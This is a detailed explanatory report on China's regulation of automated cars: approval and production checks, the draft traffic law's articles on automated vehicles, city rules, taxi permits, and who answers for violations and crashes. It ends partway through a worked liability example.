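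MIIT approves thousands of cars after testing only a few. If a maker switches to a cheaper front camera with a shorter range a year after approval, the cars it then builds may not meet the standard, even though the test car did. Production checks are meant to catch such changes. Inspectors compare cars and parts with the approved model's published parameters and with national standards, and they review how the maker checks what its suppliers deliver.

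A recall deals with defects, which can appear even in cars that match the approved design and meet every clause of the standard. For example, a heater in the camera housing may fail after two winters. The maker must then file a recall plan with SAMR and fix the defect, even though the model complied with the 2026 standard when it was approved.

The notice on the 2026 inspection campaign, *工业和信息化部等四部门办公厅关于开展道路机动车辆产品生产一致性和质量提升专项行动的通知*, lists what the agencies can do together when a product fails a mandatory standard. They can name the company publicly, suspend the model's listing in MIIT's catalogue, suspend its compulsory product certificate (a separate approval under SAMR), refuse to register the cars, and impose fines. For a maker with several thousand finished cars in stock, the refusal to register them could easily cost more than the fine, since no customer can put them on the road.

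According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, Article 101 of the draft traffic law would let the authorities order a maker or importer to suspend or stop the use of an automated driving system that endangers road safety. They could also require recalls, repairs, replacements, returns and compensation. The pilot guide already allows such suspensions for vehicles in the pilot, and Article 101 would extend them to other vehicles.

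Effective control after approval also requires good information about what happens on the road. MIIT still has to complete a supporting standard on exchanging and managing safety-event data. Until it does, the authorities will have more detailed evidence about a model before approval than afterwards, except where the pilot's reporting rules apply.

### The inspection campaign and the draft on development testing

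The four-agency campaign on production quality began on 27 August 2026 and runs for a year, so it will still be under way when the 2026 standard takes effect. According to the notice, the campaign is meant to bring order to competition among makers of new-energy cars and to protect safety. The first aim follows years of price cuts and short development times. The inspections cover, among other things, the length of development cycles, rust, and broken suspension parts, according to Xinhua.

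Automated driving comes under the heading of new technology. According to the notice, inspectors check whether makers have tested driver assistance and automated driving sufficiently and considered users' habits, operating errors and extreme conditions. They also check security and whether the logs that investigators need are complete. Because these checks overlap with the safety dossier, a maker that satisfies the inspectors in 2026 will have done part of the work for 2027. The inspections also give early warning to makers that are not ready.

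Makers had until the end of December 2026 to report the results of their own checks to the local industry authorities. The agencies visit factories and dealers, take samples for testing, and concentrate on companies with a higher safety risk or many complaints about what the notice calls irrational competition. They also plan to inspect every major vehicle-testing laboratory. Laboratories that falsify results can be fined or lose their accreditation. This part of the campaign may matter most for the 2026 standard, because the confirmatory tests prove little if a laboratory will pass any car from a valued customer.

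The campaign notice also called for technical rules on testing during development and for a way to review unusual designs. On 10 October the same four agencies published a draft notice on both subjects, and comments closed on 10 November. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* describes it as covering safety assessments of innovative designs and the testing of software functions, including those of vehicles with automated driving. The draft is still a proposal, but if the agencies adopt it, they will be able to question a maker's testing before it has a finished car to submit. Makers of L3 and L4 cars would then have to justify their testing under two sets of rules, and a sensible final text would let them use the same evidence for both.

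### Barrier removed, or cost added?

Suppliers have welcomed the standard most warmly. Gu Jianmin, chief technology officer of the French car-parts maker Valeo's China business, told Yicai that it removes policy barriers to the legal use and mass production of L3 and L4 cars. Rao Qing of the driving-software company Momenta sees the draft as the start of large-scale deployment on a common safety baseline, according to Ian. Both companies stand to sell more sensors or software if carmakers start building these cars in volume.

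Gu is right that the lack of technical requirements was a barrier, because a maker could hardly commit a factory to an L3 model without knowing what would count as a pass. But the pilot's ban on private use also kept L3 cars from private buyers. The 2026 standard doesn't change that ban or open any roads.

Ian reports that Jiang Han, a researcher at the think tank Pangoal Institution, expects makers to spend more on backup systems, powerful chips and safety documents, but thinks larger volumes will bring the cost down over time. Jiang has no evident product to sell. CCTIME also lists the cost of backup parts among the industry's unsolved problems. SESEC, which advises European industry on Chinese standards, expects less regulatory uncertainty but a higher cost of entry for companies that have not prepared. Its readers are foreign firms that would have to adapt their cars, so it has reason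 to warn them early.

These views are compatible, because the standard lowers the cost of hardware but raises the cost of compliance. Chips and cameras get cheaper as production grows, as Jiang says. The dossier, safety staff and laboratory tests cost about the same however many cars are sold. If they cost a hypothetical 200 million yuan for one model, a maker that sold 200,000 cars would pay 1,000 yuan per car. A maker that sold 5,000 would pay 40,000 yuan per car, enough to make the function hard to sell.

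This calculation supports Cui Dongshu's expectation of more pressure on smaller makers, although his association's members include large carmakers. Gu makes a similar prediction in more positive terms, speaking of the survival of the fittest. But the pilot admitted only nine makers and did little for small ones either. A published standard at least gives makers outside the pilot a definite target.

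The advantage of the largest carmakers will depend largely on whether companies can share evidence for approval. If Momenta sells the same driving software to ten carmakers, it could prepare one hazard analysis and one set of simulations for all of them, and each carmaker would add tests for its own brakes, sensors and body. That would spread the fixed cost over far more cars. If inspectors require a complete dossier from every carmaker and give little credit for a supplier's work, smaller companies will find it much harder to compete with the largest ones.

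## What else does a car need before it may drive itself on public roads?

MIIT's approval lets a maker build and sell a model, but traffic law governs whether the owner may let the system drive on a public road. The national traffic law in force in December 2026 has no provision on automated driving, so for now permission depends on the terms of the access pilot, city laws and local permits. A revised Road Traffic Safety Law would set rules for the whole country, but the revision is still a draft.

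### A law written for human drivers

The current law took effect in 2004, and the legislature has amended individual provisions three times since, most recently in 2021. It is written for vehicles with a human driver. Anyone who drives a motor vehicle needs a licence, and the implementing regulations forbid using a hand-held phone or watching television while driving.

These rules suit L2 cars, because the person in the seat is the driver, but they fit L3 badly. If traffic law still treats the user of an L3 system as the driver, watching a film on the motorway is an offence, even though the 2026 standard lets that user look away from the road. With an empty L4 taxi, it is unclear who would need the licence. Zheng Fei, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law who advised the government on the new provisions, says in Sixth Tone's *China Moves to Address Self-Driving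 Cars in National Law* that the existing law assumes a human is always in control. Zheng Zhifeng of Southwest University of Political Science and Law argues in China Youth Daily's *为自动驾驶划定安全红线* (2026) that above L2 the system is driving, so the rules for conventional vehicles cannot apply directly.

This probably helps explain the access pilot's strictest rule, which requires a licensed safety officer in the driver's seat. The old law then always has a human driver to apply to.

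The government has been trying to update the law since at least 2015. State Council agencies consulted on revisions that year and again in 2021, according to NPC Observer's *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026). The police ministry's 2021 draft had one provision on automated driving, which covered road tests and the later sale and use of the cars. It would have required a driver in the seat of any car with manual controls, monitoring the system and ready to take over, so L3 users would have gained little.

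The State Council submitted a full revision to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress in August 2026. Nine of the bill's 170 articles are in a new chapter on automated vehicles. The bill had its first reading on 25 August, and the public could comment on it from 28 August to 26 September.

There is no sign that the traffic law bill had a second reading by early December. Xinhua's *Chinese legislators hear reports on bill deliberations* (2026) lists the bills that senior legislators discussed on 4 November, and the traffic law is not among them. Such a list can leave out bills that are not yet close to a vote, but *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* still recorded the bill as a first-reading draft on 21 November. NPC Observer expects it to pass after three readings, and more than half of all the committee's members must vote for it. The committee usually meets about every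 two months, so the earliest plausible date for adoption is early 2027. The law could easily take effect after the 2026 standard does.

### What the draft would allow

Like the national taxonomy, Article 95 separates cars with driver assistance from automated vehicles at the boundary between L2 and L3. The ordinary rules always apply to cars with only driver assistance, and they apply to automated vehicles when the automated driving function is off.

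The rules therefore depend on what the car is doing at a given moment, and a police officer who sees a man reading at the wheel can't tell from the roadside whether he is breaking the law. A separate draft standard on vehicle lighting, which MIIT put out for comment in October 2026, would partly solve this by letting cars with L3 or L4 systems carry blue-green lamps that turn on and off with the system and can't be switched by hand. But the lamps would be optional, and the proposed starting date is 1 January 2028.

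Article 96 of the *Road Traffic Safety Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised Draft)* (2026), cited here in an unofficial English translation, contains the permission that the current law lacks. When the maker or importer applies for product access or an import licence, the vehicle must pass a test of whether it follows the traffic rules. The police then register the car, after which the user may activate the system on the road within its design operating conditions.

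The maker must also ensure that the system cannot be activated outside those conditions, so a warning in the manual would not be enough. If a motorway system is unsuitable for heavy rain, the car has to detect the rain and prevent the system from being switched on. Article 96 covers only activation, and the 2026 standard governs what happens if the rain starts when the system is already driving.

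The article would also change where such cars can be used. The pilot confines each model to designated roads in one city. The draft's nine articles do not require a city to open a road before the system can be activated there, so an approved motorway system could in principle work on every motorway in China that falls within its design operating conditions. The police ministry may still add conditions in its detailed rules, and the draft's support for "safe, orderly" road use would allow it to. This is still the part of the revision that matters most to private buyers, and it is why Caixin's *China Aims to Clarify Liability for Autonomous Cars* (2026) describes the bill as the nationwide framework that large-scale commercial use requires.

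The nine articles do not distinguish L3 from L4, and they set no duties for the person in an L3 car, such as holding a licence, staying sober or answering a takeover request. They also don't expressly allow that person to watch a film. The bill's ban on phones and videos at the wheel arguably lapses while the system is driving, since Article 95 applies the ordinary rules to cars whose system is off. Without an express exemption, though, an owner could still be fined for watching a film. Drunk users are a harder problem. If nobody is "driving" while the system is on, the drink-driving rules may not apply either, yet a drunk user may have to take the wheel ten seconds later.

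**Risk assessment and suspension.** The police ministry would organise the risk assessments used for suspension orders under Article 101, together with the departments responsible for vehicle products and transport. Unlike the access pilot, which has numerical thresholds, the article sets no criteria for what counts as a risk. It also doesn't specify whether assessments happen at fixed intervals or only after something has gone wrong.

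**Training and truthful claims.** Article 102 requires training for the cars' owners and managers. This leaves out people who only borrow or rent an L3 car, although they also need to recognise a takeover request. They would have to learn this from the manuals and videos that come with the car. The article also bans misleading claims, and Zheng Zhifeng expects the clear legal distinction between driver assistance and automated driving to make exaggerated advertising harder.

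**Rules still to be written.** Article 103 leaves the detailed measures on the traffic-rules test and on violation handling to the police ministry and other departments. Other authorities would write rules for what the draft calls functional unmanned vehicles, the small machines that deliver parcels or sweep streets. Some local governments already have such rules. Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, has had rules for driverless delivery, mobile retail and security patrols since July 2026. The State Council would also have to settle the details of compulsory insurance under Article 99. Even after the law passes, a manufacturer may have to wait for several of these rules before it knows exactly what it must do.

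### A driving test for the car

The police ministry is preparing the test before the law is passed. A mandatory standard on the test's contents and methods, plan number 20260050-Q-312, has been in development since 27 January 2026, and a draft went out for public consultation on 3 September, nine days after the bill's first reading. The ministry's technical committee can build on two recommended standards it already has on testing the operational safety of intelligent connected vehicles, GB/T 43766-2024 and GB/T 44850-2024.

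If both the bill and this standard are adopted, the same car will undergo tests set by two ministries. Under Article 96, the new test takes place when the maker applies for product access, so MIIT would receive the result together with the evidence for the 2026 standard. Qualified testing institutions would run the new test, and one with the right qualifications could perhaps run both. Makers in the access pilot already deal with assessors from both ministries.

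According to *安全自证成自动驾驶行业准入核心门槛* (Yin and Gong, 2026), the 2026 standard requires companies to demonstrate that their cars are safe. The police ministry's test instead checks whether a car obeys the law.

A car might satisfy the 2026 standard and still break traffic law. When a pedestrian is waiting to step onto a zebra crossing, the standard requires the car to detect her and avoid hitting her without braking so late that it endangers the car behind. The car might do this by passing smoothly in front of her while she hesitates. But if she has begun to cross, Chinese law requires the car to stop and let her cross, however much room there is. Conversely, a car that drives past a school at the speed limit as the children come out may break no traffic rule and still drive less carefully than an attentive driver would.

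The two sets of requirements also overlap, since traffic rules exist largely for safety and the June draft of the 2026 standard already covers some of them, such as police hand signals. Some duplication is harmless, if a little expensive, but contradictions would be worse. For example, if a van has broken down in a single lane beside a solid white line, a competent driver might check for oncoming traffic and cross the line, whereas a car that followed the rules strictly would wait behind the van until a tow truck arrived. If crossing counted in the car's favour in one test and against it in the other, engineers couldn't satisfy both with the same software. The drafters have to agree on such cases before the police ministry's standard is final.

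The test would also need regular revision because traffic rules change. The bill, for example, raises the speed limit for electric bicycles in cycle lanes from 15 to 20 km/h. An automated car that predicts when a bicycle will reach a junction has to allow for the higher speed, though it should already do so because some people ride faster than the current limit.

The project's 18-month cycle ends in late July 2027, and the standard would take effect twelve months after issue. If the ministry keeps to that schedule, the test becomes mandatory in the summer of 2028, a year after the 2026 standard does. Models approved in between will have met MIIT's requirements without taking the test. The chapter on automated vehicles has no transitional rule for them, so makers don't know whether those models would have to take it later.

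An automated car continuously measures and records its surroundings, which in China raises the question of who may collect geographic data. Two mandatory standards from a third ministry, the Ministry of Natural Resources, set security requirements for sensing and processing such data. SAMR and SAC issued both standards, GB 48320-2026 and GB 48319-2026, on 28 September 2026, and they take effect on 1 October 2027.

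### What the cities can and can't do

National law does not cover automated driving, and cities have written their own rules. A special economic zone such as Shenzhen is authorised by statute to adapt national laws within its territory, but most other cities' rules must be consistent with national law.

Shenzhen used its power early, with regulations on intelligent connected vehicles that have applied since August 2022 and that the city amended in 2026. The original version allowed cars from the national or the local catalogue on the road once the police had registered them. L3 and L4 cars had to have a driver at the wheel, ready to take over. "Fully automated" cars could do without one, but only in areas that the traffic police had designated.

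Beijing's regulations on automated vehicles, in force since 1 April 2025, cover L3 and above. They support the use of these vehicles as private cars, buses and taxis, and provide for a pilot stage on public roads after testing and demonstration. Sixth Tone reports that both cities allow automated driving only in limited locations, and that differences between local rules have led to inconsistent decisions about who is responsible for crashes.

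Shanghai's measures on testing and demonstration took effect on 30 October 2026 and run for five years. Three city departments issued them as an administrative document, which ranks below the legislation of Shenzhen and Beijing. A commercial service needs MIIT's approval, registration with the police, and the usual permission to carry passengers or goods. The measures also require companies to suspend operation at once after certain serious crashes and report them.

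By the end of 2025 Shanghai had opened 3,173 roads to self-driving cars, totalling 5,239 km across about a third of the city's territory, according to the annual report of the city's working group (上海市智能网联汽车测试与示范推进工作小组, *上海市智能网联汽车发展报告（2025 年度）*, 2026). The group sorts roads into four classes of complexity, plus motorways and expressways, and the tests a car must pass depend on the class. Cars send data, video and any remote commands to a public platform as they drive. If something goes wrong, a remote operator can take control after the car has carried out its minimal-risk manoeuvre.

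A city's permission for automated driving ends at its boundary, which is a problem because the best early use of the technology is on motorways. Shanghai has connected its test roads in Jiading with those of Taicang and Kunshan, two neighbouring cities in Jiangsu province, and the two sides recognise each other's test qualifications. Repeating such agreements for every pair of neighbouring cities in China would take a very long time. A national rule such as Article 96 would make most of them unnecessary.

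### One taxi, from approval to fare

Commercial transport requires further permissions. The transport ministry's guide to safe transport services by automated vehicles, a trial document from late 2023, covers buses, taxis, coaches and goods lorries. Operators need the same business licences as conventional operators, and they may not use automated vehicles to carry dangerous goods. Under the guide, an L3 or L4 taxi must carry a driver or a safety officer. A "fully automated" taxi may rely on remote officers, with at least one for every three cars, if the city government agrees and the taxi stays within a designated area.

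The table uses the example of an L4 taxi that a company wants to run in Shanghai as a fully approved product, outside the testing and demonstration programmes.

| What the taxi needs | Who gives it | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the maker and product access for the model | MIIT | In force; the 2026 standard applies from 1 July 2027 |
| A pass in the traffic-rules test | A qualified testing institution | Proposed |
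| Compulsory product certificate | A certification body under SAMR's supervision | In force |
| Compulsory traffic insurance | An insurer | In force; special rules for automated vehicles proposed |
| Registration and number plates | Shanghai's traffic police | In force |
| A taxi licence for the company and a transport certificate for the car | Shanghai's transport authorities | In force |
| Consent to use remote safety officers | The city government or the departments it puts in charge | In force, but national and local rules differ |

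MIIT's approval takes the longest. If the access pilot still applies, the taxi also needs a safety officer in the driver's seat, so its operator could carry paying passengers but would not save the cost of a driver.

Registration is routine by comparison, although the draft traffic law would add two checks. Under Article 13, the police would compare a commercial vehicle's details with the operator's transport licence. A company that owns a vehicle would also have to name a licensed driver as the vehicle's manager. That rule makes sense for a delivery firm's vans, but applying it to a car that may not have a steering wheel shows how much of the bill is still written for human drivers.

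The last permission in the table is the least certain. Read literally, the transport ministry's guide requires a member of staff in every L4 taxi, because only Level 5 counts as fully automated. But Shanghai's measures allow L4 test and demonstration cars to run with nobody on board. Both are administrative documents, and the ministry has evidently tolerated what the cities are doing. A company that plans to buy ten thousand taxis would want a firmer assurance. It saves little on wages with one remote officer per car, the normal ratio in Shanghai, but up to two thirds with one officer for three cars, so the business depends heavily on this approval.

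Once the company has everything in the table, it can start taking bookings through its app. Local rules may require a little more. Jiangmen, for example, makes companies in its paid pilots publish their charges. Shanghai adopted a new taxi ordinance on 20 November 2026, which takes effect on 20 December, according to local television. An October draft included an article that encouraged and guided the use of automated taxis but would not have licensed any.

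Automated taxis have carried passengers in Shanghai for some time without meeting most of these requirements. In the city's demonstration programme, 13 consortia had permits for 192 vehicles by the end of 2025 and had completed about 556,000 orders. This route is quicker because the city authorities can handle nearly all of it, and because Shanghai lets a technology company team up with an established transport operator that already has the business licences. It suits a few hundred cars in one city, but a company that wants to run the same taxi in thirty cities would have to go through a separate local procedure in each.

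### The target for 2030

Under the industry plan of September 2026, China would move well beyond this stage. The plan calls for large-scale use of automated vehicles by 2030, and for highly automated driving on motorways, urban expressways and some city streets. It covers passenger cars, buses, long-distance freight and urban delivery. It sets no target number of vehicles, so officials will have some freedom to decide whether the country has met the goal.

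The plan also lists the laws that have to change first, which cover product access, road traffic safety, road transport, surveying and mapping, and insurance. Only the traffic law has reached the legislature so far. If it passes in 2027 and the traffic-rules test becomes mandatory in the summer of 2028, carmakers will have about two and a half years to get models through the complete procedure and onto the road in large numbers. The first two L3 models needed eighteen months just for approval to drive in a single lane. The goal looks achievable for L3 on motorways, where a few large carmakers could add the function to cars they already sell by the hundred thousand. For driverless taxis on ordinary city streets, it depends largely on whether the transport ministry rewrites its staffing rules.

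## Who answers for a violation or a crash while the system is driving?

Even an automated car with every required permission will sometimes break a traffic rule or hit someone. Suppose an automated taxi runs a red light and knocks a woman off her bicycle. Someone has to accept the police penalty, which Chinese officials call violation handling, and someone has to pay her hospital bills. Whoever pays the bills may be able to recover the money from someone else, such as the company that built the faulty system. These can be three different parties, although news reports on the draft traffic law often treat them as one.

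As of December 2026, existing law governs violations and crashes that occur while the system is driving, with extra rules for cars in the access pilot. The draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law would change who accepts the penalty but leave the compensation rules almost unchanged.

### Who pays the victim today

Article 76 of the Road Traffic Safety Law and the traffic provisions of the Civil Code determine who compensates the victim. The insurer that sold the car's compulsory policy pays first. Under the limits regulators set in 2020, it pays at most 200,000 yuan per crash, and the costs of a serious injury soon exceed that.

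Who pays the rest depends on what the car hit. If two motor vehicles collide, the side at fault pays, and if both were at fault, they divide the loss in proportion. If a motor vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist, the vehicle's side pays the whole remaining loss, or less if there is evidence that the pedestrian or cyclist was also at fault. Even if the vehicle's side did nothing wrong, it can owe up to 10%. It owes nothing to a person who ran into the car on purpose.

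This works reasonably well for automated cars, because the injured cyclist can claim without first finding a fault in the taxi's software. But "the vehicle's side" may include an owner, a user, an operator and a maker.

Article 1209 of the Civil Code covers cars used by someone other than the owner, such as rented or borrowed cars. The user pays, and an owner or manager who was also at fault bears a corresponding share. *聚焦“开门杀”“好意同乘”等 最高法发布司法解释* (2026), a report on the news site Huanqiu, describes a Supreme People's Court interpretation that has clarified this rule since 30 June 2026. If the victim claims against both, the user owes the full amount, and the owner shares the debt to the extent of the owner's fault. The victim can't collect more than the loss. An owner who lends out an L3 car without explaining what a takeover request sounds like could well be at fault.

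The user of a private L3 car is probably the person who switched the system on. In a driverless taxi, the user is more likely the operating company, since the passenger has only bought a ride.

A victim can also claim against the maker or seller if a defect in the car caused the crash. A user or insurer who has already paid the victim may try to recover the money from the maker or seller on the same basis. Whether a car that meets the 2026 standard can still be defective is a separate legal question.

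### The pilot, Shenzhen and Beijing

The 2023 pilot guide treats penalties and compensation separately. According to Duan and colleagues, police who stop a car for a violation give the notice to the safety officer. If a roadside camera records the violation, they notify the operator. In both cases, the operator and the safety officer must go to the police together with a report on what happened. If the police suspect that the automated driving system caused the violation, they also call in anyone else who may be responsible, possibly the manufacturer.

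The guide largely follows Article 76 for a crash with the system active. The operator pays the car side's share and can then recover it from the maker, the system's developer, a supplier of roadside equipment or the safety officer if they were at fault. The victim therefore has one local company to claim against.

The original 2022 version of Shenzhen's regulations places more responsibility on the person in the car. If there is a driver, the driver accepts the penalty and pays the compensation, even if the system was driving. If a fully automated car has nobody at the wheel, its owner or manager is responsible for both. Whoever pays can claim against the maker or seller if the car was defective. An L3 owner in Shenzhen could therefore be fined for something the car did while she was legitimately looking away.

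Beijing has less freedom because it isn't a special economic zone. Only the national legislature can set the basic rules of civil law, so Beijing's regulations can organise crash investigations but can't replace Article 76 or the Civil Code. *Autonomous Vehicles Regulation in Beijing*, by Yu, Zhu and Zheng, lists insurance and crash liability among the main difficulties in drafting those regulations. The research received funding from Baidu and Huawei, which both have an interest in who is held liable. The paper also describes a dispute among Chinese scholars, some of whom wanted to follow Germany and turn the scattered local rules into national law as soon as possible.

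| Rules | State in December 2026 | Who accepts the traffic penalty | Who pays the victim beyond the insurance | Who may finally bear the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National traffic law and Civil Code | In force | Normally the driver | The vehicle's side, usually its user | The maker or seller, if a defect caused the crash |
| Access pilot | In force | Operator and safety officer, and others if the system is suspected | The operator | Anyone at fault, including the maker |
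| Shenzhen, original 2022 text | In force since August 2022, amended in 2026 | The driver, or the owner or manager if there is no driver | The same person | The maker or seller, if the car was defective |
| Revised Road Traffic Safety Law | Draft, first reading only | The maker or importer | The vehicle's side | The maker or seller, if a defect caused the crash |

### What Articles 97 to 99 of the draft would change

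Under Article 97 of the *Road Traffic Safety Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised Draft)*, the maker or importer deals with the police when an automated vehicle commits a violation while the system is active. The Chinese phrase is 接受处理, literally "accept handling", which the police use when they ask a motorist to come and settle a ticket. The unofficial English translation has the vaguer "handle the matter".

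A maker that thinks the violation had nothing to do with the automated driving function has to prove it. Suppose the owner has taped over the number plate to avoid motorway cameras, and the police stop the car while the system is driving. A photograph of the plate should be enough to prove that the function was not involved. The maker would find this much harder to prove if the car had run a red light.

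Article 97 does not specify who must prove that the system was active. When a camera catches a car speeding, Article 120 requires the police to notify the owner or manager, who has thirty days to respond. The owner of an L3 car may reply that the system was driving, but she probably has no record that the police would accept. Article 100 requires the manufacturer to give the police the data they need to handle violations, which they could use to check her claim.

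Article 130 sets ordinary fines at only 50 to 200 yuan, or up to 500 yuan in serious cases, unless another article provides otherwise. A company also has no driving licence to lose. But if one software error made 100,000 cars each commit one 200-yuan violation a month, the maker would owe 20 million yuan a month. The police would also have good evidence for a suspension under Article 101, which the maker would fear far more than the fines.

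Under Article 98, if a car crashes while the system is active, the police may retrieve its data and collect other evidence, and the maker must cooperate. If the evidence needs expert analysis, the police must use a qualified institution. Under Article 87, which covers crashes generally, the parties receive a copy of the analysis and have three days to ask for a second analysis, which leaves someone in hospital very little time to find an expert on driving software.

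The draft also doesn't settle who takes on the driver's duties after a crash. Article 85 requires the driver to stop, help the injured, call the police and put out warning signs. An empty L4 car can stop and perhaps place a call, but it can't put out warning signs. The pilot guide does require the operator's control room to call the police if the safety officer has not.

Article 99 makes liability insurance compulsory for automated vehicles and leaves the details to the State Council. It doesn't specify who has to buy the policy, whereas for ordinary cars the owner or manager must. It also encourages makers, importers, owners and managers to buy commercial cover.

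The State Council will also have to decide what affects the premium for compulsory insurance. Article 22 ties it to a car's violations and crashes, which gives human drivers a reason to be careful, but an owner can't make an automated driving system drive more safely. If the maker accepts the penalties and the owner's premium still goes up, the owner pays for the maker's mistakes. Possible solutions are to charge the maker or to price the insurance by the safety record of the model and its software.

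### Does the draft make carmakers liable for every crash?

Several news reports gave that impression. Yicai Global's *China Revises Its Road Traffic Safety Law to Include Self-Driving* (2026) reported that the maker or importer would be held responsible for an accident while the system was active. Cui Dongshu of the China Passenger Car Association told the outlet much the same. Huang (2026), in *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law*, treated violations and crashes together.

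The wording of the draft doesn't support this. Article 97 covers violations. Article 98 covers crashes, but it deals with evidence and contains no rule on compensation. The compensation rules are in Article 91, which repeats the scheme of the present Article 76, under which the insurer pays first and the rest depends largely on fault. Article 91 makes no exception for automated vehicles. Article 93 requires makers and sellers to compensate victims if a defective product caused the crash or made the damage worse, but it applies to any car and also covers defective helmets.

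Caixin more accurately reported that the maker's new responsibility covers only traffic violations. MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026) did the same, and added that the maker can avoid a penalty by proving that the violation was unrelated to the technology.

The mistake matters because the fine can be far smaller than the compensation. If the taxi in the opening example runs the red light and causes 800,000 yuan in injuries, Article 97 determines who accepts a fine of perhaps 200 yuan. Who pays the 800,000 yuan depends on Article 91 and the rules on defective products.

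The reports are still partly right. When a system is driving instead of a person, a crash caused by bad driving is more likely to come from a fault in the system, so victims and insurers will have more reason to claim against makers. A maker that accepts the penalty when its system runs a red light will also find it awkward to argue later that the system worked properly. But a court would still have to find a defect, and accepting a penalty doesn't prove one.

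### What the Supreme People's Court told judges

The Supreme People's Court issued its opinion on disputes involving artificial intelligence on 7 September 2026, while the draft law was still open for public comment. Article 11 covers crashes involving automated vehicles and cars with driver assistance. The opinion guides judges on how to apply existing law and doesn't create a separate liability scheme. The court left out questions on which there was no consensus yet, according to its announcement, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026).

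The court's research office published an explanatory note on the same day. According to An Ranran (2026), in *读懂最高法新规*, under the note, judges apply the ordinary rules on traffic accidents and defective products until the legislature passes special ones. A judge first divides responsibility among the parties to the crash, for example between the car and the lorry, and then decides, according to the cause, who on each side finally bears that side's share. If a defect caused the crash, the victim can claim from the maker or seller.

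Most cases so far involve driver assistance, according to the CCTV report *最高法明确智能驾驶汽车致损责任承担规则* (2026). In these cases, a defect in the car and a mistake by the driver may together cause the damage. The opinion allows the victim to sue the driver and the maker or seller together, under provisions that include Article 1172 of the Civil Code. Each pays according to its share of responsibility, and if the court can't determine the shares, they pay equally. In 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University describes this as sharing between human and machine, with the company paying the machine's share.

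Suppose an L2 car's emergency brake fails to react to a stopped van while the driver is reading a message, and 600,000 yuan of damage remains after insurance. If a court can't tell which failure contributed more, the driver and the maker each owe 300,000 yuan. The explanatory note argues that this helps victims when the driver can't pay and the insurance is too small. The help is limited, because under Article 1172 each party owes only its own share. If the driver has no money, the victim may get only the maker's 300,000 yuan.

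The opinion has no corresponding rule for automated driving. Zhang Li, dean of the law school at China University of Political Science and Law, told An Ranran that this was probably because there is no driver once the system is driving. He added that someone in the car might still be responsible for failing to supervise the system, and that too few automated cars had been on the road, outside tests and demonstrations, for the court to draw general rules from experience.

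This explanation fits L4 better than L3, because an L3 user is not driving but must still respond when the system issues a takeover request. Article 1172 is also a general rule of civil law, so a judge can still apply it to an L3 user and a maker who each contributed to a crash, despite the court's silence. Neither side can be sure that a judge will do so until there are decided cases.

Consumers can claim against makers and sellers for false or misleading descriptions of a car's automation level, intelligence, performance or use. A buyer who paid for "autonomous driving" and received an L2 car may have such a claim even if the car never crashes. If the seller's conduct amounts to fraud, the consumer protection law allows extra damages of three times the price, or 600,000 yuan on a 200,000-yuan car. Claims from a large group of buyers could therefore cost a maker far more than most crashes.

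Civil compensation doesn't protect a driver from prosecution. Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026) reported in February that drivers remain fully responsible for safety after they switch on driver assistance. In one of the top court's guiding cases, a drunk man fitted a device to defeat the car's driver monitoring and went to sleep in the passenger seat. The car drove for twenty minutes before it stopped. He received a month and a half of detention and a fine of 4,000 yuan. The September opinion adds that a person who uses such a device and causes a crash can be prosecuted if the conduct amounts to a crime. These rules concern L2 and don't settle how the law treats drunk L3 users.

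### Who has the data

Many cases will depend on a few seconds of data showing whether a person or the system was driving. An ordinary crash recorder stores data such as speed and braking around the moment of impact, which isn't enough to show this. GB 44497-2024, the mandatory standard for automated driving data recorders, is meant to fill this gap. The recorder logs when the system was switched on or off, issued a takeover request or began a minimal-risk manoeuvre, and stores more detailed data around a collision.

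The pilot guide requires both kinds of recorder. According to Duan and colleagues, the data must identify the car and the recording system, and cover the car's movement, the operation of the automated driving system, the surroundings, and the actions and condition of the people in the car. A judge can then compare what the system detected with what the user was doing.

After a crash, the maker and operator have two hours to upload video to the local authorities' platform. The video must cover at least the time the system was on between 15 seconds before the crash and 5 seconds after it. They then have three working days to give the police their own report. A company that fails, without good reason, to provide the information may be held responsible for the crash.

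Under the second limit, the required video can end before the car hits anything if the system switches off one second before impact. Most companies would presumably upload the whole recording, and the police can ask for it. But investigators most need to see what happened next when a system disengages just before impact.

Makers in the pilot must keep their safety-monitoring data for the long term. Shenzhen's original regulations require cars to store at least the 90 seconds before a crash or failure and to keep that data for at least 30 days. An injured person who first sees a lawyer after two months could be too late to obtain it, unless the police have already secured a copy. Some local rules now refer directly to the national recorder standard, GB 44497-2024. Xinjiang's testing measures of September 2026 require recording under that standard, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*.

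Recorded data helps a victim only if the victim can get access to it. Makers usually hold the data and understand it best, while the injured person may have only a photograph of the damaged car. Ji Xuehong of North China University of Technology argues in Liu Xi's *“临危甩锅”成历史！* (2026) that the party with more information should carry more of the burden of proof. He adds that the data can also protect a maker, for instance by showing that a user ignored a takeover request or used the system outside its limits.

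The September opinion lets courts order makers, sellers, operators and others who control the data to hand over true and complete event records, as far as the case requires, to find out why a crash happened. This gives the victim access to evidence but doesn't reverse the burden of proof. If a party to the case refuses without good reason, the court's general rules on civil evidence allow the judge to assume that the missing records would have hurt that party's case. Draft Article 97 puts a burden of proof on makers, but only for traffic violations.

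The opinion contains no specific rule on systems that hand back control a second before impact and leave the driver with the blame, so Liu Xi's suggestion that it may end the practice is too optimistic. It does make the tactic less useful, because a judge can order the records to be produced, find that the system missed the obstacle, say, five seconds before the crash, and treat this as evidence of a defect, regardless of who was in control at impact.

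### An unanswered takeover request

An L3 car is travelling on a motorway at 100 km/h when the rain becomes heavier than its design operating conditions allow. The system issues a takeover request, but the person at the wheel has dozed off. After four seconds the request gets stronger. After ten seconds the system begins a minimal-risk manoeuvre, moving into the slow lane while braking gently. Eight seconds later the car hits a broken-down lorry at 50 km/h and injures the lorry driver in the cab.

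The lorry driver had put his warning triangle 40 m behind the lorry, although the law requires 150 m on a motorway. The lorry's side lost 1.2 million yuan. Assume a court assigns 75% of the fault to the car's side and 25% to the lorry's.

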